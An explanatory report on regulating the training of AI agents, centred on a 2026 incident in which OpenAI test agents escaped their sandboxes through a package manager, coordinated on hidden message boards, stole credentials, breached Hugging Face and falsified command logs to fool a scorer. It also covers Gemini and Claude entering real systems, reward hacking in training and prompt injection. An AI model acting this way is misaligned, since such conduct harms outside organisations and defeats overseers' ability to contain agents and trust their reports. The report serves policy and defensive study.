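# Regulating the development and training of AI agents: what strict rules and security practices would require

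## AI agents, how they are trained, and where rules can apply

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps toward a goal, with limited human direction. A chatbot answers a question and stops, whereas an agent asked to fix a software fault will open files, run the program, read the error messages and try again, sometimes for hours. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists writing code, processing invoices, ranking job applicants and issuing refunds among the ways businesses use agents.

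European lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act before agents were in wide use, and they borrowed much of its design from product safety law. Under that design, a company finishes a system, someone assesses it, and it goes on the market. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that this approach depends on a system having clear bounds at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that agents often have neither. The paper opens with an example in which Anthropic gave its model Claude an office vending machine to run, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked and at one point proposed delivering goods in person. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop in Anthropic's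 offices did much better. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation. Good results in one office were a poor predictor of results in the next, which is a problem for any rule that relies on a single assessment before release.

During OpenAI's own tests in July 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the model as a research model for internal use only. A rule that takes effect when a product reaches customers would not have covered it. Anyone who wants to regulate agents therefore has to ask when a rule could apply before release, which developers it should cover and how much it may require of them.

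### The model and the harness

Almost every current agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it through further training.

A model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. It becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns planning to the model, while the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Some writers use a separate word, "scaffold", for the prompts and tool definitions that a programmer prepares in advance. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds that the two layers blur once an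 agent is running, and "harness" below covers both.

In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) follows one request through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project to newcomers. The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, the name of the current folder and, last, the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns a short piece of reasoning and a tool call, a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's text to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, so that the next output can draw on that text. Further tool calls might write a diagram into the file and check the result. The loop ends when the model produces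 an ordinary message instead of a tool call, reporting that the diagram is there, and control returns to the user.

One request to an agent can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and nobody writes the sequence in advance. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that the word "agent" now mostly refers to such systems, not to workflows in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps. An inspector therefore cannot tell from the harness's code what an agent will do, though the code does show what it could access.

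The permission note in the prompt only describes the model's limits. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems, enforces them. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and that tools a user connects from elsewhere need their own guardrails. Two agents with identical weights can therefore pose quite different risks. Nannini and colleagues also point out that the company responsible for the model may not be the one responsible for the agent.

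### The stages of development

Development starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. The run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months, so it is the easiest stage for a regulator to notice. The model takes no actions yet. Rules for this stage can require a developer to give notice of the run, protect the weights or keep the run below a certain size. Under EU guidance, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pretraining run and includes all later development, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

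The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well. To train an agent, developers build environments, which are simulated settings with tools and, usually, an automatic grader. Hugging Face's catalogue *Environments* includes a collection of 1,000 artificial environments with 10,000 tasks, and a simulated wildfire that agents have to contain with water and firebreaks. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe such environments as central to how the leading labs train their models, and cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. A rule that covers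 only pretraining therefore omits a growing share of what makes an agent capable.

Reinforcement learning is also where a model begins to act. It needs access to a command line to learn to use one, and many programming tasks begin with installing packages, which are pieces of software that other people have published online. OpenAI ran some of its training tasks in sandboxes, which are virtual computers in the cloud, and turned off internet access for part of them. It still gave agents access to a package manager, a service inside the company that could fetch software from the internet. Any such connection could give an agent a way out of its sandbox. Scoring can increase the risk, because if an agent gets a high score by an unintended method, such as finding the answers, training makes it more likely to use that method again. A developer can therefore harm people outside the company well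 before it has anything to release.

Testing carries a similar danger. To measure a model's full abilities, testers often loosen the restrictions that customers will have, and OpenAI acknowledges that it ran its cybersecurity evaluations with weaker safeguards than its released systems have. Test results are also becoming less reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before deployment. A rule for this stage can cover both what a developer tests for and how it isolates its tests.

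Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before release. Staff may have the model write code or run experiments, with access to systems that no customer's agent would have. A company can use a model this way for as long as it likes without releasing it, so a rule tied to release may never apply.

A developer can release a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which nobody can undo. Other people then modify this open-weight model by training it further or building a new harness. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for governing models while they run and found that fifteen use technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model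 itself. Further training could also remove the controls inside a model, although controls on the hosting platform could survive.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers usually want to regulate only the most capable models, which they must identify before anyone has tested them. Most use training compute to do this, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. (FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and measures hardware speed.) *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends this measure as a proxy for risk because it is quantifiable and developers can estimate it before training begins, which allows early intervention.

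The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for large language models of the "dense" kind, in which the whole network works on every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters (another word for the weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works out the correction. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

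6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That puts the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in a 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked. The developer would need about five and a half times as much compute to cross the US threshold.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission accepts any method as long as the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, checks one method against the other. These models use only part of the network for each token, so P counts only the active parameters. Training the largest model took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than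 a twentieth of the EU threshold.

What counts toward total training compute is partly a legal choice. The European Commission counts fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and the generation of private synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards. It excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train another model. A quick estimate based only on pretraining tokens omits the compute used to generate the many attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, when agents acquire much of their skill.

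The largest omission is the compute used when the model runs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that, with 10,000 times the computing power at run time, might perform like one trained with 10^27. This is only an illustration. The same essay cautions that returns flatten, and that a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the compute might be unable to use most of it. Run-time compute still matters in practice for agents, because they use more of it when a long task takes hundreds of tool calls or many copies work at once. Ansari found that the EU's Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code of practice all leave out run-time compute. Improvements to an agent's harness aren't counted either.

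Ansari seems right to conclude that thresholds are a useful first screen but cannot govern what happens after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a possible fix, which is to lower the threshold to perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy computing at run time.

### Five kinds of duty

The rules for a developer above the threshold may range from a duty to publish a document to a ban on going further. The table lists them from mildest to strictest.

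| Duty | What the developer must do | Who decides what is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report safety plans, test results and incidents | The developer |
| Outside checking | Let auditors or evaluators examine its models, records and safeguards | Often still the developer, whose own plan the auditors check |
| Government-set standards | Meet requirements on, for example, sandboxes or the security of weights | A public authority, in general rules |
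| Licensing | Obtain approval before a training run, internal use or release | A regulator, case by case and in advance |
| Limits on pace | Keep training or research within a cap, or delay it | A government, or several by agreement |

An auditor can confirm that a developer fully followed its safety plan even if the plan is weak. Government-set standards address this problem because the government, rather than the company, decides what the plan must contain. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects to the voluntary accord between the US administration and AI companies because it lets the companies decide how far their own oversight goes. Licensing goes further than standards by requiring a developer to get the regulator's approval before it proceeds, whereas a developer subject only to a standard may proceed and answer later for any breach.

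One scheme can combine licensing with limits on pace. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which specify thresholds. Training above a lower threshold requires a licence or monitoring, and training above a higher one is illegal. The thresholds are 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP in Aguirre's proposal, and 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in one of Scher's. Training the model with 200 billion parameters would require a licence or monitoring under Aguirre's proposal and would be illegal under Scher's.

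"Strict" regulation here means government-set standards, licensing or limits on pace, backed by penalties and a power to stop work, without which a standard is close to advice. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with billions in revenue can treat a fine alone as a cost of doing business. Taking a model off the market also does little about an agent still in training, so an authority would need the power to halt the training run or test.

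## OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face, July 2026

The breach began while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using an evaluation called ExploitGym. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Nobody had told the agents to leave the test environment or to attack another company. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, contains the fullest chronology.

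### From a message board to a breach

The problem began in training two months earlier. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files in Google Drive. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible, but the agent could not do it without internet access, which it lacked. After reasoning at length, the agent tried to get online through Artifactory, the package manager OpenAI ran for its agents. The attempt failed but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, wrote a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Within a day more agents had found such notes and were adding their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

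By 26 May, agents had used information on the message board to help find a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory. At about the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed forbidden internet access. The activity continued through June.

On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced it to the test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to move through the network, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the volume of agent activity brought Artifactory down. On 5 July responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. That day and the next, OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flaws it knew about and built a replacement. Cybersecurity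 tests resumed on 7 July.

Agents were back on the internet just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. Later that day one of them started a new message board, this time writing messages in folder names. On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running without a login, and used it as a base. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

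The attack on Hugging Face's own systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents combined the exposed credentials with weaknesses in how Hugging Face processed datasets, first to read secrets from its servers and then to run commands on them. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers (the live server processes that handle datasets), took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging, as well as some private data.

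Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity connected with Artifactory. By then, agents were deep inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. At 14:43, they used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and they told Hugging Face. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

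Agents running on two OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. The main model was the unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and which only a small number of its staff used. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could already use a version of Sol, but in these tests it ran without the safeguards in customers' versions. Agents running on Sol repeated one of the attacks on a different server and copied some private data into a public dataset. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, attributes about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and 5% to Sol.

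### What a rule could have required

Many separate runs shared one login to Artifactory. This let agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart leave messages for each other, and it gave them a first step towards administrator rights. A rule could require a separate, short-lived credential for each run, limited to what the task needs, which would also make it easier to trace an action to a particular agent. Separate credentials alone would not have been enough. Artifactory was not designed to hide one user's activity from another, and agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing the shared login.

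The sandboxes were offline except for the route through Artifactory. A developer could have this arrangement and still comply with a rule that agents must be "offline" during tests. The rule would have to cover indirect routes and require a second barrier that holds if the first one fails. OpenAI closed the routes it had found and resumed testing within days, and the agents found another route almost at once. The rule could also set conditions for restarting after an incident, such as having someone outside the team running the tests try to break out of the repaired environment.

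Switching off safeguards is harder to regulate, because a model whose filters block hacking would score badly on ExploitGym whatever its real ability. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, does not lower its score, so a rule could let developers remove filters for a test only if they add monitoring and stronger isolation. OpenAI used such monitors on many training runs and most internal coding work, but says they did not run on these tests. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely and expanded its monitoring in response.

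Many of the tasks may have had no solution. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. A ban on impossible tasks would be difficult to apply, because often nobody knows whether a hard security problem has a solution. A more practical rule would require that agents be able to report a task as impossible and stop without a penalty.

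OpenAI's training had also rewarded the kind of behaviour that later caused the harm. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the test setup, copied the original and received a high score. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the website had no way to set one. The agent searched its environment, gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this sort of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

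A rule could require developers to search their training records for such cases and to correct or halt a run when the rate passes a set level. It would need careful drafting, because developers sometimes want an agent to find clever shortcuts, and OpenAI says the boundary is hard to draw. Inspectors would also need access to training transcripts, because test scores measure how well the finished model does its tasks, not how it learned to do them.

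The last failure was organisational. One team saw the message board and the internet access in late May. On-call staff saw the board again on 27 June and let the test continue. The leaders who handled the incident of 5 July did not know that the board existed or grasp what it meant. Each group knew only part of what had happened, and nobody had a clear duty to stop the run. A rule could require a developer to name the people who can halt training or testing, to say which events must be reported to them, and to keep a halted run stopped until one of them approves a restart.

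### OpenAI's four remedies

OpenAI's plan has four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

OpenAI is moving high-risk code into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control, one around the sandbox and one around the wider group of machines. High-risk runs are no longer allowed to reach the live internet, directly or through another service, though some can use cached pages. The company is also building tools that use its own models to look for ways to escape containment.

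OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring of any of its models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which the model uses tools. Severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The 27 June test, which continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it, would have stopped under this rule unless somebody could show that it was safe. The pause rule may be the most useful of the changes to put into law, because an inspector can check compliance against time-stamped records.

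OpenAI is adding alignment training, which aims to make a model pursue what its developers intend. The training rewards agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping, and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for intervening in a training run when bad behaviour appears. For incident response, it is writing down which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who may stop or restart a run.

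OpenAI went further for a time and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. It had also shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights.

These measures are sensible, and most of them match the failures closely. But they are voluntary, so OpenAI can relax any of them when a deadline approaches, and it describes several as still in development. OpenAI says its internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board review the work, but neither is a public authority. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

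### What METR and Redwood Research found

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents acted as coordinators. One assigned work to hundreds of others, and its recruiters persuaded agents that were low on budget to risk failing their own tasks to help the group.

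METR also found that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for clues to how their test, ExploitGym, would be scored. Early coverage, such as that of Fortune (2026), said the agents were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets, but they could already produce the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. The published paper on ExploitGym had led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Hiding the answers better would probably not have prevented the breach.

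Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but most of those on the board joined anyway, though a few refused. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified records of commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while it ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people. But monitors and accident investigators rely on these records, so a rule on record-keeping would need to require logs to be kept where agents cannot alter them.

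OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. The agreement excluded the earlier events in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards and the planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where its text notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the research model. The three of them had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, for much of the analysis, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. It also acknowledges that it was conscious of not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its findings.

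Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, calls the exercise an excellent precedent in a summary of the same title. It is better than a company's word alone, but it corroborates only what the agents did in one week of July. The public still depends on OpenAI to learn what went wrong in training and whether the remedies work.

### Google and Anthropic

Other developers had milder incidents. On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the protected systems of three real companies during a test in May. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) explains that an outside firm, Irregular, ran the test, in which Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one. The test environment had an unintended internet connection. Gemini got into one company's systems by guessing passwords and into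 the other two with login details it found in a public repository. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google said the model stopped once it had established that the companies were real, and that it did no damage.

Irregular says it notified the developers concerned in late July. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September, because it did not consider the episode an example of misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google may be right, since Gemini seems to have mistaken its target, but the model still accessed the companies' systems without authorisation. If a law requires developers to report "misalignment", they will decide for themselves which break-ins count. A duty to report any unauthorised access would leave them less discretion.

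After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and on 30 July reported three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth, from January 2026. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the January case, which Anthropic found only while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It had discovered the January break-in seven months after it happened, so even a strict reporting deadline would have achieved little without a duty to look for incidents.

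On 9 October Anthropic described more cases, from both evaluations and everyday internal use. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits of a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the earlier break-ins. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. These cases show that a rule covering only hacking tests would be too narrow, because a model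 doing ordinary office tasks can also act on other people's systems.

### Was this just bad security?

A sceptic could argue that governments should enforce general security law and leave AI development alone, because these were familiar security errors. OpenAI shared a login across many runs, connected its sandboxes to a service with internet access and let a test continue after an alert. On 19 July the agents got further into its systems through a publicly known Linux flaw. Hugging Face users had left their credentials where anyone could find them. Irregular's tests had a duplicated name and an internet connection left on by mistake. OpenAI itself writes that old fundamentals such as least privilege and strong authentication are as vital as ever.

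The sceptic is mostly right about containment. Regulators would do better to take rules on credentials, network barriers and patching from existing security standards than to invent new ones. But OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents still got out through flaws that even the maker of Artifactory didn't know about. A conventional audit in June could have found the shared login and the indirect route to the internet, but probably not those flaws.

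Security rules also mostly protect an organisation from outsiders, but OpenAI had trained this intruder itself and had rewarded it for similar behaviour during training. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions that ChatGPT customers get. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI has the most to gain from it. If it is even roughly right, much of the danger depended on how OpenAI had trained and instructed the model, which an ordinary security inspection would not examine. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that OpenAI similarly called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security.

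Carelessness at one company does not explain the whole pattern, because a similar incident occurred at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models like these. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test on 28 July, and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Rules on dangerous testing would therefore have to cover outside evaluators, including government bodies, as well as developers.

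## Official security guidance for AI agents

A regulator could start with existing security advice such as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). ASD's ACSC, the cyber security centre of Australia's signals intelligence agency, wrote it with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. CISA (2026), one of the two American co-authors, announced it on 1 May, a week before an OpenAI agent first tried to get online through Artifactory.

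The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Some businesses already use agents to rank job applicants, which is hard to reconcile with that advice. The agencies also suggest considering whether something simpler would do the job before using an agent. They want organisations to secure agents within the frameworks they already use for other IT systems, rather than treat AI security as a separate discipline.

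### Prompt injection and other risks

Prompt injection is text that an agent reads and wrongly takes as an instruction. It works because the harness combines the user's request, a stranger's email and the contents of a web page into one text prompt, and the model has to work out which parts to obey. An attacker therefore needs access only to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware.

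The agencies recommend setting a clear order of priority for the model's instructions and filtering malicious instructions out of its inputs, but they expect input controls to solve only part of the problem. They give no figure for how often agents still follow injected text. They also warn that existing security evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, so a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another.

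Even a low rate would give a persistent attacker good odds. Suppose an agent follows one injected instruction in 100, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 emails then succeeds at least once with this probability:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

The numbers are hypothetical, but they show why an organisation should also limit what an agent can do once an attacker has fooled it.

The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its work requires. In the agencies' example, a company uses an agent to handle purchase approvals and, to reduce friction, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal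 because the actions were carried out through a trusted agent. Design and configuration risks include checking permissions only when an agent starts up, so that outdated permissions stay in force.

Behaviour risks can arise without an attacker. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a real case that the Australian agency connected with its guidance. An AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the agent could not put the customer back on the list.

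Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, which let one malicious tool or false output affect a whole system. Accountability risks arise because several agents may each make part of a decision and leave long, scattered logs, which make it hard to tell what went wrong.

Many of the agencies' examples involve an outsider who turns an agent against its owner, but nobody outside OpenAI directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The agencies had anticipated parts of that case, warning that attackers can steal credentials that agents share, that agents may bypass their instructions to reach a goal, and that a rogue agent may work through hidden channels.

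### The controls

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access that its present task needs. The agencies would limit access to particular resources and operations, end it when the task ends, and bar agents from changing their own privileges. The limit is difficult to set because an agent chooses its own steps, so nobody knows beforehand exactly what access it will need. If the limit is too tight, the agent fails, and staff may respond by giving it broad access permanently.

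Each agent should also have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys. The organisation keeps a registry of authorised agents, periodically compares it with the agents actually running, and refuses access to any unlisted agent. For sensitive actions, an agent receives a credential only when it needs one. Separate identities let staff trace an action to one agent and cut off that agent alone. But an agent that follows an injected instruction still has a valid identity, so this control is better for tracing and containing harm than for preventing it.

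A trusted registry serves a similar purpose by limiting agents to the tools and versions the organisation has checked. This protects against attackers who publish malicious tools under names similar to legitimate ones. The agencies also recommend plain, standard tool descriptions, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive ones. A registry offers less protection against flaws in the approved tools. For example, OpenAI had chosen the Artifactory service for its agents, but the service's maker did not know about some of the flaws the agents exploited.

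The agencies want a person to approve any action that could do serious or irreversible damage before an agent takes it. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. The breach of Hugging Face is a reason to doubt this safeguard, since few of OpenAI's agents refused to take part.

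Phased deployment means starting an agent with little access and autonomy, expanding them as evaluations support it, and reducing them after failures. Each expansion needs its own trial. Anthropic's shop agent did well in the company's offices but then lost money at a newspaper's headquarters. The agencies also note that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

The agencies advise logging prompts, tool calls, the agent's reasoning and any change in its privileges. They also advise keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. They recommend several independent monitoring systems that compare agents' reports with system logs. This could expose falsified command records like those METR found. Agents can work faster than people can follow, so the agencies want automated monitoring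 that can raise an alert or pause an agent. Storage is a practical limit, because agents produce large and often repetitive logs.

### A coding agent with access to email

Suppose a software company gives an agent access to its support mailbox and code repository. Each morning the agent reads customers' bug reports, fixes what it can and replies. One email contains an ordinary complaint followed by injected instructions to send the company's private code to an outside address and weaken the product's login check. The table covers each control in turn.

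| Control | Effect in this example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can reach one mailbox and one repository, but no passwords or customer records | It can leak or damage the code in that repository |
| Separate identity | Staff can see which agent acted and cancel its access at once | The access works until somebody notices |
| Tool registry | The agent cannot install a program that the email recommends | It can misuse its approved email tool |
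| Human approval | A person must approve each outgoing email and each change to the product's code | A hurried reviewer may approve both |
| Phased deployment | For the first months the agent only drafts replies and fixes | The email may arrive after the company has relaxed the limits |
| Logging and monitoring | An alert follows when the agent attaches code to an email, and the log identifies the message that caused it | The code may be gone before anyone responds |

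Human approval is the only control in the table that could stop both harms once the agent is in full use. It may also weaken fastest, because a person who approves fifty harmless replies a day will probably stop reading them closely.

The company could rely less on the reviewer by splitting the work between two agents, following the agencies' advice to separate roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". The first would read the mail and write a short fault report, without access to the code. The second would edit the code but have no way to send it, or anything else, outside the company. Injected text might still reach the second agent through the fault report, so the company would have to check what passes between the two, and a person should still review changes to the login system.

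All these controls are in the harness or the company's own systems, so the company can apply them whether it rents a model from a developer abroad or runs an open-weight model itself.

### Singapore's framework and the American standards

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026, three months before the Five Eyes guidance. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, calls it the world's first framework with a comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents, in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, wrote the framework around four tasks: assessing and bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls, and enabling users to act responsibly.

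Compliance is voluntary. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* adds that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and that the framework covers any organisation deploying agents in Singapore, whether it builds them or gets them from someone else. An updated version followed on 20 May. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the update includes case studies from companies and new material on systems with several agents, third-party agents and automation bias. Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, would undermine the reviewer in the example above.

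The Singaporean and Five Eyes documents both recommend limiting risks in advance and keeping people responsible. Singapore's is a guide to deploying agents responsibly, whereas the Five Eyes agencies advise against using agents for sensitive work until standards mature. Singapore's framework covers developers only when they deploy agents. A company that used its own agent to answer customers in Singapore would be covered, but one still training its agent probably would not.

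In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets voluntary standards for industry, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates AI models. On 17 February 2026, CAISI launched an initiative to promote industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents the main problem as a lack of confidence that could slow adoption. It also lists cementing American dominance in technology among the aims.

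Progress since then has been slow. NIST took comments on agent security until 9 March and on agent identity until 2 April. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), the second post in a NIST series on identity and authorisation, came out on 27 October. Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft classification of attacks on AI systems, followed on 9 November. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary.

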